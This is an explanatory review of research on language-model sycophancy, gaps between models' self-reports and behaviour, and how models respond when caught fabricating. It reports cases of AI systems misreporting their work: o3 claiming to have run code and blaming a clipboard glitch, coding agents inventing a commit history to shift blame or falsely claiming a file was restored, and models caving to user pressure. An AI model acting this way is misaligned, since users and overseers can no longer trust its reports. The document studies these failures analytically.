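Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether models are sycophantic only because human raters reward agreement. If so, models should keep their answers when challenged before post-training begins. The study used 741 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from 30 openly available models. These ranged from early pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, to the released version.

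At each checkpoint, the model read a short first-person account and judged whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. In one, the narrator put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same answers. The user then disagreed with the verdict, questioned it, or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening.

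They measured capitulation as the increase in the probability of reversing the verdict when the model met disagreement instead of the neutral remark. At the end of its first pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 had a 0.46 probability of reversing the verdict after the neutral remark and about 0.70 after disagreement, so its capitulation was 0.24. Counting all reversals after disagreement as capitulation would have made the figure almost three times as high.

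Most of the models already capitulated to challenges before post-training, which then raised capitulation in some and lowered it in others, with a median change of 0.11. OLMo 3's capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps when its developers added data containing instructions, before post-training began. K2-Horizon already capitulated at its earliest available checkpoint. Apertus mostly kept its answers until its developers fine-tuned it on example replies, which raised its capitulation from 0.10 to 0.27.

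Post-training had a much clearer effect on which answers a model reversed when challenged. Hermes 3 and Meta's chat model both started from the same version of Llama 3.1. On the peanut account, disagreement raised the probability of reversal from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model. Two models with similar average scores can therefore be weak on different questions, and a test on one set of questions may miss many of these weaknesses.

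These results make it unlikely that human raters are the only source of the habit. Models may also pick it up from conversations in their pretraining data. But Huang and Cai can't isolate the cause, because the data, the training method and sometimes the model's size changed together.

They also cite a study with a different result, in which models' tendency to abandon their own correct answers after a simple challenge was largely absent before post-training and present afterwards. Both results could be correct, since a model may have different reasons for following a user's opinion over a planted verdict than for abandoning an answer it worked out itself.

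### Challenges that involve a contradiction

Most of these experiments test whether a model defers to someone who disagrees with it, rather than whether it shows dissonance. A user who says "You are wrong!" is disagreeing with the model. To confront the model with its own inconsistency, an experimenter would show it two of its own statements and point out that they conflict. A model can accept that it got a sum wrong without having contradicted itself. An objection can also be a legitimate reason to reconsider, although Kumaran and colleagues found that models give contrary advice too much weight.

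Sokol and colleagues came closest to a real confrontation when they used the models' own concessions to challenge them. In one prompt, the user reminded the model that it had defended 50 per cent confidence in an earlier claim, and demanded that it treat an established fact the same way. Dissonance theory would lead us to expect the model to protect its more important belief, so it should have withdrawn the concession and kept the fact.

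The models that gave way abandoned the fact instead. But a model that merely deferred to the user would have done the same, because the user had drawn out the concession and then pressed for one particular way of resolving the conflict. To distinguish deference from dissonance-like behaviour, an experimenter could point out the contradiction without suggesting which statement to give up, and add a control condition that attributes the same two statements to another speaker.

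## Comparisons of what models say they value with what they do

A model's statements can also conflict with its behaviour, as when it says that it never makes up sources and then cites a nonexistent article. Calling this a betrayal of principle assumes that the first statement reflected something stable that persists across conversations and influences the model's behaviour. If it didn't, the model has only produced two inconsistent pieces of text, just as it can seem to change a secret choice that it never made.

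Researchers ask models about their values or habits and then measure their behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to 12 post-trained models and tested them for behaviours such as risk-taking and sycophancy. Post-training made questionnaire answers much more stable, but only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction expected from people, close to the 50 per cent that chance would give. Telling a model to play an agreeable character made it describe itself as more agreeable but hardly changed how sycophantic it was.

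This may be partly the fault of the questionnaire. Broad traits such as agreeableness are poor predictors of specific acts in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

### One conversation or two

In June 2026, largely the same team tried a better measure in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They used the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts what people do from their intention to do that particular thing. They asked a model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. In people, intentions of this kind correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

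The study tested eleven models on four tasks. In the sycophancy task, the model answered a moral dilemma, saw a conflicting opinion and answered again. In the honesty task, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice, so "honesty" here means having well-calibrated confidence rather than avoiding lies or fabrications. The other two tasks were a card game that measured risk-taking and a test of implicit bias, in which the model matched social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".

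Each model did each task under 54 conditions: 27 settings, each with two versions of the questionnaire. One version of the sycophancy questionnaire was about relying on independent judgement, and the other was about deferring when uncertain. The researchers calculated correlations across these conditions within each model, so they measured whether a model's behaviour varied with its own statements, not whether models that call themselves independent behave more independently than others.

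In one set-up, the task followed the questionnaire in the same conversation. In the other, it began in a new conversation with the same settings. The last two columns of the table show how closely a model's statements and its behaviour each matched across the two set-ups.

| Task | Statements and behaviour, one conversation | Statements and behaviour, separate conversations | Match between set-ups: statements | Match between set-ups: behaviour |
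|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (calibration) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

When what models said and what they did were measured in the same conversation, the mean correlation between the two for honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking was 0.40, close to the human figure. When they were measured in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy but mostly remained for honesty. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.75 to 0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.38 to 0.66) kept a clearly positive correlation overall. The correlation for Qwen3 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

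Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why statements and behaviour might agree. With common-cause coupling, something stable that the model acquired in training shapes both, so they should still agree when the model can't see its earlier answers. With context priming, they agree only because the questionnaire is still in the context window when the model acts. The sycophancy results point to priming. Models described themselves similarly in both set-ups, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other.

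It's less clear what caused the priming. The researchers noticed that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it, so a model that has just read several questions about deferring may defer more, whatever it answered. We could test this by keeping the questions and replacing the model's answers with different ones, or by attributing the answers to another model. Without such a test, the 0.47 could reflect ordinary carry-over from the context rather than a tendency for models to act as they said they would.

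Honesty is the best candidate for a common cause, but the researchers call this result provisional. The two policies in the honesty questionnaire were reporting calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable. Because these are not opposites, the researchers could not run a check that would have removed the effect of each model's general style of answering.

A common cause can also make what models say differ consistently from what they do. The more strongly a model said it intended to be unbiased, the more stereotyped its associations were, whether the two were measured in the same conversation or in separate ones. Kocielnik and colleagues suspect that safety training shaped what the models say about bias more than it shaped their associations.

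### Self-descriptions that fit any assistant

Even a stable self-description may not describe the model that gives it. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar tested this by comparing models' predictions about themselves with predictions that didn't depend on self-knowledge. They used nine behavioural tests and nine models, and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. In the sycophancy test, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned correct answers under pushback in each of many academic subjects, then asked it to predict those rates and correlated its predictions with the real ones.

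| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
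| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The 0.35 for other models' answers has a slight advantage, because averaging several answers removes noise that a single answer still contains. In a fairer comparison, each model's predictions fitted its own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25, so its account of itself described other models nearly as well.

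One possible excuse is that models all behave alike, which would leave little for self-knowledge to add. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of behaviour specific to a model as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between its behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be about 56 per cent. Their estimates ranged from about 4 per cent, for which academic subjects a model finds hard, to about 97 per cent in tests of whether agents break the policies they work under. So on some tests there was plenty for the models to know about themselves. (Predicting how a long task will unfold is also hard in its own right.)

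The models may have had a little self-knowledge. When they saw the exact questions, their predictions of their own behaviour added slightly to what could be predicted from other models' behaviour (partial correlation 0.12). But a model could also achieve this by reading the questions well. The three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not describe themselves significantly more accurately than the smaller ones.

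The test that came closest to examining a professed commitment to honesty measured lying under pressure. A model's description of itself predicted when it would lie with a score of only 0.08, compared with 0.73 for predictions based on the behaviour of other models.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared models with one another instead. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and had 25 models answer each one 30 times. The models' answers were very consistent, but their average correlation with how 151 people rated the models' behaviour was only 0.09. The correlation for wordiness was higher, at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Contreras suggests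 that post-training teaches models to present themselves coherently without making them behave that way.

### Stated and revealed preferences

How well a model's stated values match its choices also depends on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap* (January 2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues compared 24 models' stated rankings of 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They got the stated rankings by asking each model which of two values mattered more. In one version the model had to pick one, and in another it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

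When the models had to choose every time, the match between the two rankings varied widely. The match was much closer when they could give a neutral answer about the values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. By the standard formula, a value's positions in the two rankings would typically differ by about six places at 0.2 and three and a half at 0.7. When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

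Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, which explains why the gap shrank and grew without any change in the models. Leaving them out of the stated ranking removes comparisons in which the model had no clear preference. Leaving them out of the dilemmas as well can remove nearly all the choices, and those that remain are too few to support a ranking. Between 48 and 100 per cent of the models' answers about the values were neutral, so a forced ranking attributes many preferences to a model that it doesn't express when it can answer neutrally.

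Some apparent gaps between what models say and what they do come mostly from scoring errors. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), two AI agents appeared to act against their stated conclusions in 26 and 22 per cent of cases, largely because the program that extracted those conclusions often picked the wrong option from sentences that mentioned several. When the agents had to put their decision in a marked field, the rates fell to 0.7 and 1.8 per cent.

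Other results show that models do have some stable preferences. For *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had five models compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs. In separate queries, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The two resulting rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models couldn't see their earlier answers, so they couldn't have copied them. However, the two questions are very similar, and the prompt described the choice as subjective, which may have invited the models to give their own preference.

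The models' preferences had much less influence on how well they worked. When Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) promised seven models that the best essay, translation or other text would lead a sponsor to fund a certain outcome. Judges preferred the text written for an outcome the model had ranked highly in 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to do its best, judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time.

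A preference is a weak basis for a principle if it predicts the advice a model gives but not the effort it makes. A commitment to honesty could stop a model from inventing a reference only if it influenced how the model writes references, not just how it answers questions about honesty.

### Hypocrisy or no commitment

Some of the evidence fits the description of a hypocrite, who professes a standard, breaks it, and usually presents their conduct as better than it is. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On a test of tool misuse, they denied nearly all misuse when asked about themselves, but their answers about AI agents in general partly tracked what the models themselves did.

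The models may therefore have had relevant knowledge that they didn't apply to themselves. To test for concealment, Blandfort and Pawar used a list experiment, in which the respondent reports only how many statements on a list are true and so never has to admit to any particular one. The method did not improve the self-reports where direct questions had failed. This is evidence against deliberate concealment, although the researchers say they can't rule it out. A model could also have learned to write favourably about itself without knowing the truth.

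Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, had four models state their rules for 45 kinds of harmful request, then tested in fresh conversations whether they followed them. Llama 3.3 70B behaved as its rules predicted in 25% of tests and OpenAI's o4-mini in 80%, the lowest and highest rates of the four. Most violations involved rules the model had called absolute.

Two of the models had stated absolute rules for over 70 per cent of the categories, so most violations were bound to be of absolute rules, and this pattern need not indicate hypocrisy. DeepSeek-V3.1 followed its absolute rules more often than its conditional ones. o4-mini's high score excludes the 13 categories for which it gave no clear rule. A keyword filter also counted any substantial reply without one of 48 refusal phrases as compliance, so it may have missed refusals worded differently. The exact scores are therefore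 doubtful, though the gaps between stated rules and behaviour are too large to dismiss.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) makes the most direct claim of hypocrisy. Given a man and a woman, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet first judged the man more likely to be the pilot. After some unrelated questions, they read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about a "Person X" who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. They then rated Person X's judgement for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness on seven-point scales. The median rating was 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude, compared with medians of 3 to 4 for people.

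Vitali and Banaji interpret this as condemning someone for reasoning the models had just used. But in another experiment, the same models said in at least 99 per cent of trials that no nurses perform surgery. If so, anyone who has performed surgery is a doctor, even if more men than women work as doctors. The man and the woman are then equally likely to be doctors, and Person X is wrong by the models' own figures. The models' low ratings may be harsh but aren't clearly hypocritical. A fairer test would have Person X repeat the model's own judgement about the pilot.

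Alternatively, the models may have had no commitment to break. The sentence "I never make up sources" could be a description of the model's habits, a promise, or an endorsement of a standard. As a description it is false, and Blandfort and Pawar's results give little reason to expect such descriptions to be accurate. As a promise it may be defective. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies to AI agents a condition from the philosophy of language, that a promise is defective if the speaker cannot do what they promise. A model cannot keep a promise never to make up sources if it can't reliably tell a remembered reference from an invented one.

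Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots can assert things. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, argue that chatbots are "proto-assertors", an intermediate category that accommodates the arguments on both sides. On this view, a chatbot's statement of its principles could carry some commitment, though less than a person's would.

A model that predicts its own behaviour poorly might still endorse a standard it fails to meet, just as people who lie can sincerely think lying is wrong. But if the standard has any influence, the model should at least apply it when checking its own work. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own bad code more leniently than the same code in a user's message.

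Sycophancy seems better explained by a lack of commitment, because models didn't act on their stated intention in a new conversation. Implicit bias looks more like hypocrisy, because the gap between what models profess and what they do is stable, although nothing in the results suggests that the models know about it. We don't have a comparable test for invented sources, which would involve asking a model about its citation habits in one conversation and counting its false references in others.

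### What happens when a user quotes a principle back

If the model is a hypocrite, quoting its own statement of a principle back to it should have an effect that quoting someone else's statement of the same principle would not. Quoting the model would expose a conflict between its conduct and a standard it already holds, which is how the induced-hypocrisy procedure is supposed to work in people. The model might then behave better or defend itself. Any improvement could carry over to later conversations if the standard were already stable.

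If the model's earlier statement was not a commitment, quoting it only adds text to the context window. The quotation may still work, as the questionnaires did in the one-conversation tests of sycophancy, but writing only "Don't make up sources" would work equally well. The model's apology and renewed promise would also give the user no reason to trust the references in the next conversation.

The studies that reminded models of their values had mixed results. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, and repeated the dilemmas. A few small models then made choices closer to their rankings, but many models, including all the Claude models, moved further away. This is a weak test of how models respond to confrontation, because nobody told them that their earlier choices had contradicted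 their rankings, and a list of 16 values gives little guidance in any one case. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such prompts improved agreement by about 23 per cent with three values but only 4 per cent with six.

Asking a model to think about its values before it gives advice may not make the advice match them more closely. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values that four models said should guide a piece of advice with the values in the advice itself. When the models reasoned in writing before they answered, agreement fell slightly in three of them and rose in Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.45 to 0.42, compared with 0.30 for random labels. The measure treats a value that the advice never mentions as neutral, so some of the disagreement may only mean that the advice was brief. Correcting the finished advice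 improved agreement more than correcting the reasoning did.

A user who wants accurate references is therefore probably better off asking the model to check each one than asking it to reflect on its honesty. To test whether quoting a model's own words back to it adds anything, an experimenter could present the same principle as the model's earlier statement, as another model's statement, or as a plain instruction. Fewer fabrications in the first condition than in the other two would be evidence of a commitment. Kocielnik and colleagues propose a related experiment, in which a model would be shown how its past behaviour had differed from its self-reports, to see whether it could make the two match.

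## Reports of models confronted with their own fabrications

The most detailed account of how a model responds when a user exposes its fabrications concerns o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-release o3 Model* (Chowdhury, Johnson et al., 2025) describes more than a thousand conversations that Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, used to test a version of o3 shortly before its release. People wrote some of them, and an AI agent tasked with eliciting false claims wrote others. The model couldn't run code in these conversations, but in 71 of them it claimed to have run code on its own laptop. Slashdot's *OpenAI Puzzled as New Models Show Rising Hallucination Rates* mentions one of these imaginary laptops, a 2021 MacBook Pro that o3 claimed to have used "outside of ChatGPT".

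### o3 and the lost prime number

In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number, and o3 gave a long number. When the user questioned whether it was prime, o3 replied that the statistical evidence was overwhelming. When the user pressed further, o3 claimed to have checked the number with SymPy, a Python mathematics library, and gave the output, including timings.

When the user then pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, o3 accepted this but blamed a typing error. It claimed that it had generated a real prime and lost it through a clipboard glitch. It said the original was gone because it had already closed the Python session.

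o3 gave up the number but kept the story about running code. The user's evidence left room for this, because divisibility by 3 only proves that a number isn't prime. A typing error would explain that just as well as an invented test would. To refute the story itself, the user would have had to show that o3 couldn't run code at all.

Chowdhury and colleagues were unsure what caused this behaviour. They mention three possible causes: hallucination (a model's plausible but false statements), sycophancy, and reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. But these affect other models too, and OpenAI's reasoning models were more likely than its GPT models to claim falsely that they had used a code tool. The researchers therefore suggest two further causes.

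One possible cause of fabrication is training that rewards only correct final answers, which may encourage a model to guess, or even to pretend to run code if pretending sometimes helps it reach the right answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues more broadly that training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. It gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which was asked the same question three times and told to answer only if it knew, and gave a different wrong date each time.

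The other suggested cause is that o3 has no access to its earlier reasoning. The model produces hidden reasoning before each reply, and the software removes that reasoning from the context before the next turn. When the user asks how o3 tested the number, the context contains o3's claim that the number is prime but not the reasoning behind it, so the model can only construct a plausible account.

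Missing reasoning could explain the later excuses, but not a false claim in the model's first reply, when its reasoning was still available. An easy test of this explanation would be to leave the reasoning in the context for half of the conversations and compare how often the model admits in each half that it ran nothing. Missing reasoning can't be necessary for this kind of behaviour, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also invented actions and excuses, and they had no private reasoning.

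The excuses suggest another explanation, which is that o3 was imitating human dialogue. A human programmer might mistype a number, lose something from the clipboard or close a session too early, but o3 had no keyboard, clipboard or Python session. Its replies read like a programmer's side of a conversation. However, a model protecting its earlier claim for some other reason might also borrow excuses from human writing.

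We can't estimate from the 71 conversations how often ordinary users would encounter such claims, because the agent was looking for them. According to Slashdot, o3 gave false information on 33 per cent of the questions in PersonQA, an OpenAI test about people, compared with 16 per cent for the older o1. That gives users more false statements to object to, but the test doesn't measure how the model responds when they do.

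### Claude Fable 5's admission

A case from September 2026 went quite differently. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports on how well AI agents answer questions about collections of financial documents. One of the models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, also helped prepare the paper. While doing so, it gave Sánchez accurate tables of results along with three claims it had no basis for.

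It misdescribed what one of the project's programs did. It said the study had no test of questions that require several linked look-ups, although such a test was central to the study. It also predicted hostile reviewers' objections based on a panel of models whose make-up it had not checked. All three claims had the same confident tone as the accurate tables.

Sánchez noticed inconsistencies in Fable 5's account of the study, distrusted its assurances and checked the source documents. The model then listed the three things it had made up and concluded, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." The admission came 51 minutes after the first false claim.

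The admission is plain, but it may not have been the model's first response to being questioned. The published account quotes it but not the assurances that Sánchez distrusted, which may have been defensive. Sánchez is both the author of the account and the user in it, and treats the incident as a single observation that does not show how often Fable 5 fabricates.

The admission is more informative than a general apology because it separates the true statements from the false ones. Many models give up correct answers when a user objects, and a model that was only yielding to an objection might have retracted the tables too. However, Sánchez may already have told Fable 5 which claims were false, in which case the model only had to repeat them. A better check would be to accuse a model of making up something true and see whether it admits to that too.

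Fable 5 also wrote that it had invented the statements "to sound complete". This stated motive is weaker evidence than the rest of the admission, because documents can confirm that a claim was false but not why the model made it. A model can give a sensible reason for a choice that was partly random, as Shkolnikov found with numbered options.

Sánchez had documents that directly contradicted what Fable 5 had said, whereas the user in the prime-number conversation had only shown o3 that one number was wrong. This difference in evidence may explain why Fable 5 admitted more than o3, so the two cases don't show that newer models are more likely to confess. Developers can also train models to admit their failings, as OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes, so a model's candour may simply result from training.

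Sánchez could not have spotted the problem from Fable 5's tone, although the model's stated confidence was a good guide to its accuracy on the study's own questions. When the model had only the relevant documents to search, 94.8 per cent of the answers it gave with a confidence of 90 or more out of 100 were right by the study's original scoring. Its average confidence in those answers was 94.5. A model can be well calibrated when asked for an answer and a confidence figure and still mix invented statements with true ones in ordinary conversation.

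### What happens in ordinary conversations

Both of these cases involved researchers, but *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) studied members of the public. It started with 11,429 English-language conversations about Python code, which people had with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 on a website that gave the models no web access and no way to run code. Language models picked out conversations likely to contain misconceptions, and the researchers read 754 of them. In 450, the user seemed to expect something the model couldn't do, such as opening a link or drawing a picture.

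A keyword search found an explicit refusal in only 30.7 per cent of these 450 conversations. The rate was 62.9 per cent when users wanted an image or other non-text output, but 25.3 per cent when they expected web access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because a model can't fake a picture in plain text but can easily write as if it had read a web page.

Users also seemed to learn less from failures that were easier to hide. Of the users who expected web access, 18 per cent expected it again in another conversation, whereas nobody repeated a request for a picture. Some users who shared links presumably never discovered that the model hadn't opened them. But the difference may also exist because people who couldn't get a picture stopped using the site.

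Some users did object. In one conversation, the model was choosing moves for a chess piece and claimed to be getting its numbers from a random function. When the user said they suspected it had made the numbers up, the model replied that they had been "purely hypothetical examples", which reinterprets the earlier claim without quite admitting that it was false. Another user asked how the model was using a code repository they had linked to. The model conceded that referring to the repository "was not necessary", as if it had chosen not to open the link.

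In a third case, the user wanted a program to analyse a weather dataset. The model couldn't open the file, so it guessed the column names. When the program crashed, the model told the user to check that the dataset had loaded correctly and that the columns existed, although it had made up the column names itself.

Pressure from a user can also lead a model to start fabricating. One user repeatedly asked a model for the contents of a log file at a path the model had made up as a placeholder. At first the model correctly replied that it had no access to any log files and that the path was only an example. After more requests, it invented the contents of a log file, a program to read it, and the program's output. The model abandoned a correct answer to give the user what they wanted, though someone who saw only the end of the conversation might mistake this for defensiveness.

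O'Brien and colleagues did not count the fabrications in their sample or how often users challenged them. Even with both counts, we wouldn't know how often people notice a fabrication, because someone who notices one may close the window without challenging it.

### Coding agents that misreport their work

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a user's computer, so they have more opportunities to misreport what they have done. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports on GitHub and confirmed 547 safety failures. They labelled 86 of these as deception, meaning that the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, and 53 as fabrication, which required forged evidence such as a fake log. An incident could have both labels, and neither label implies intent.

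In one incident, a developer told an agent to keep the existing design of a program's data-collection code. The agent rewrote it anyway, and the program crashed. The agent then explained the crash with an invented commit history (the record of who changed which code and when) that deflected blame from its own changes. It later admitted, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it."

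By the time the agent wrote this sentence, the conversation contained the crash, the false history and presumably the developer's complaints. Although the sentence sounds like someone admitting a guilty impulse, a model could have written it by summarising that material. It is good evidence that the agent eventually acknowledged the false story, but poor evidence of why the agent told it.

In another incident, in September 2025, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, it claimed to have restored the file and reported that a comparison with the earlier version showed no differences, but the changes were still there. A third agent excused a skipped step by claiming to have relied on "visual scanning", an ability it didn't have.

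These reports probably make agents look more defensive than they are, because developers have more reason to report an agent that wasted their time with false assurances than one that admitted a mistake and fixed it at once. But the reports also leave out fabrications that nobody noticed. Al Hasan and Biswas accept that their figures can't be used to estimate how likely any type of failure is.

The software around a model may also be at fault. Al Hasan and Biswas looked for the cause of 15 incidents and attributed nine to the model and six to the surrounding software. If an agent wrongly claims to have restored a file, it may have made the whole thing up, or it may have issued a command that failed and never checked the result, and the two would look the same to the developer.

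### Six kinds of reply

The replies in these reports fall into six kinds. In denial, the model keeps its original claim, as when o3 insisted that its number was prime. In a new justification, it gives up part of the claim but offers a reason that makes the rest look acceptable. In replacement fabrication, it answers the objection with another false claim, such as the one about the restored configuration file. In blame-shifting, it faults the user or something else. The other two kinds are plain admission and excessive apology.

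*The Polite Liar* (2025) describes an exchange from October 2024 in which a model made up an exact time for Tokyo. When the user asked whether it was sure, the model began its reply by saying they were "absolutely right" and apologising for the confusion, although the user had only asked a question. This looks like a stock response to doubt, which the model could have produced just as easily if the time had been correct.

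Anyone who wanted to count these replies would need more than the words of the reply, as the last column of the table shows.

| Reply | Example | What the person counting would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | o3 insists that its number is prime | Whether the original claim was in fact false |
| New justification | GPT model calls its "random" numbers hypothetical examples | Whether the reason could be true |
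| Replacement fabrication | Claude Sonnet 4.5 claims to have restored a file | Whether the new claim is false too, and whether a tool misled the model |
| Blame-shifting | Agent invents a commit history to explain a crash | Who or what actually caused the problem |
| Plain admission | Claude Fable 5 lists what it made up | Whether the model would also confess to inventing something true |
| Excessive apology | Model apologises for "confusion" about the time in Tokyo | Whether it corrects the error or only apologises |

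A single reply can belong to several kinds. o3's clipboard story was both a new justification and a fabrication, because there was no clipboard. A model can also give different kinds of reply over time. The agent with the invented commit history first shifted the blame and later admitted the fabrication, so counting only its first or final reply would miss one of the two.

Only the first four are defensive, and none of the six is dissonance-like unless the model would reply differently if the false statement were someone else's. None of the reports tested this. One test would be to relabel o3's earlier replies in the prime-number conversation as another assistant's, then ask o3 to respond to the user's objection. If o3 made the clipboard-glitch excuse for the other assistant too, the excuse would have little to do with protecting its own claim.

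### How one false statement leads to others

Models also support their false statements when nobody has objected. Zhang, Press and colleagues showed this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), which tested ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set was about whether a number was prime, and the second was about whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given university. The third was about whether a traveller could get from one city to another using a list of flights.

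The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time, before they had done any of the work needed to find the answer. They were often wrong, and then wrote an explanation to match. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 was not prime because it was 13 × 745. (That product is 9685, and 9677 is prime.)

Zhang and colleagues then opened a new conversation and asked about the supporting claim alone, such as whether 13 was a factor of 9677. ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent. So the models had often made claims they would have rejected if asked about them separately, which Zhang and colleagues call snowballing.

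Those percentages may be somewhat too high. All the claims the models had to check were false, so a model that tended to answer "No" would have scored well even if it could not tell true claims from false ones. Mixing in true claims would reveal such a tendency.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models made these claims "for consistency" with their first answer. This is simpler than the process in Festinger's theory, though it sounds similar. In most writing, an explanation that follows "No" gives reasons for "No". An experimenter could test whether authorship matters by having the user suggest the wrong answer and the model supply the explanation. If the model invented just as many false factors, context carry-over would be enough to explain snowballing.

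Asking the models to work step by step before answering eliminated the errors on the senator questions and reduced them to at most 10 per cent for prime numbers and 30 per cent for flights. But about 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining errors followed from a mistake in an earlier step. Today's reasoning models work through problems before answering by default, so the original yes-or-no experiment is mainly of historical interest.

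The effect also appears in longer answers by newer models. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the factual claims in models' long responses and compared how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim with how often one followed a supported claim. The ratio was 1.08 for Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

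This doesn't mean that the larger model fabricated more. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported fell from 74 per cent in the smallest model to 29 per cent in the larger one. Multiplying by the ratios gives the chance after an unsupported claim:

- smallest model: 0.74 × 1.08 ≈ 0.80
- larger model: 0.29 × 1.71 ≈ 0.50

The larger model was therefore more reliable in both situations, but a first false claim raised its chance of making another by about 21 percentage points, compared with 6 for the smallest model.

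Some of this could be due to the subject, since a model that knows little about a minor politician will make several false claims about them in a row even if none causes the next. Chakrabarti therefore looked only at responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. This partly rules out that explanation, but a response can still move from a familiar part of a subject to an obscure one.

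He also used a stronger model to adjust a weaker model's next-word probabilities, but only in the stretch between a false claim and the claim after it. This prevented between 21 and 60 per cent of the second fabrications, depending on the model. The result is better evidence of cause and effect than the ratios are, but because the adjustment relied on information from the stronger model, it doesn't show that the weaker model could have stopped by itself.

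When a user objects to a false statement, the statement and everything the model wrote to support it are still in the context. o3 had already described a SymPy check and its output before the number turned out to be divisible by 3. Blaming a typing error was consistent with all of that earlier text, while admitting the fabrication would have contradicted most of it. Snowballing may therefore produce defensive replies even if the model has no particular tendency to defend its own statements. It also gives users a reason to check a doubtful claim in a new conversation, where the supporting text is absent.

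### The missing experiment

Researchers appear not to have published an experiment in which they get a model to say it is honest, catch it in a fabrication and then confront it with both. In the reports above, users objected to fabrications but rarely had a statement of principle from the model to quote, and nobody compared their objections with a control. The reports therefore can't show how common any of the replies is or what causes it.

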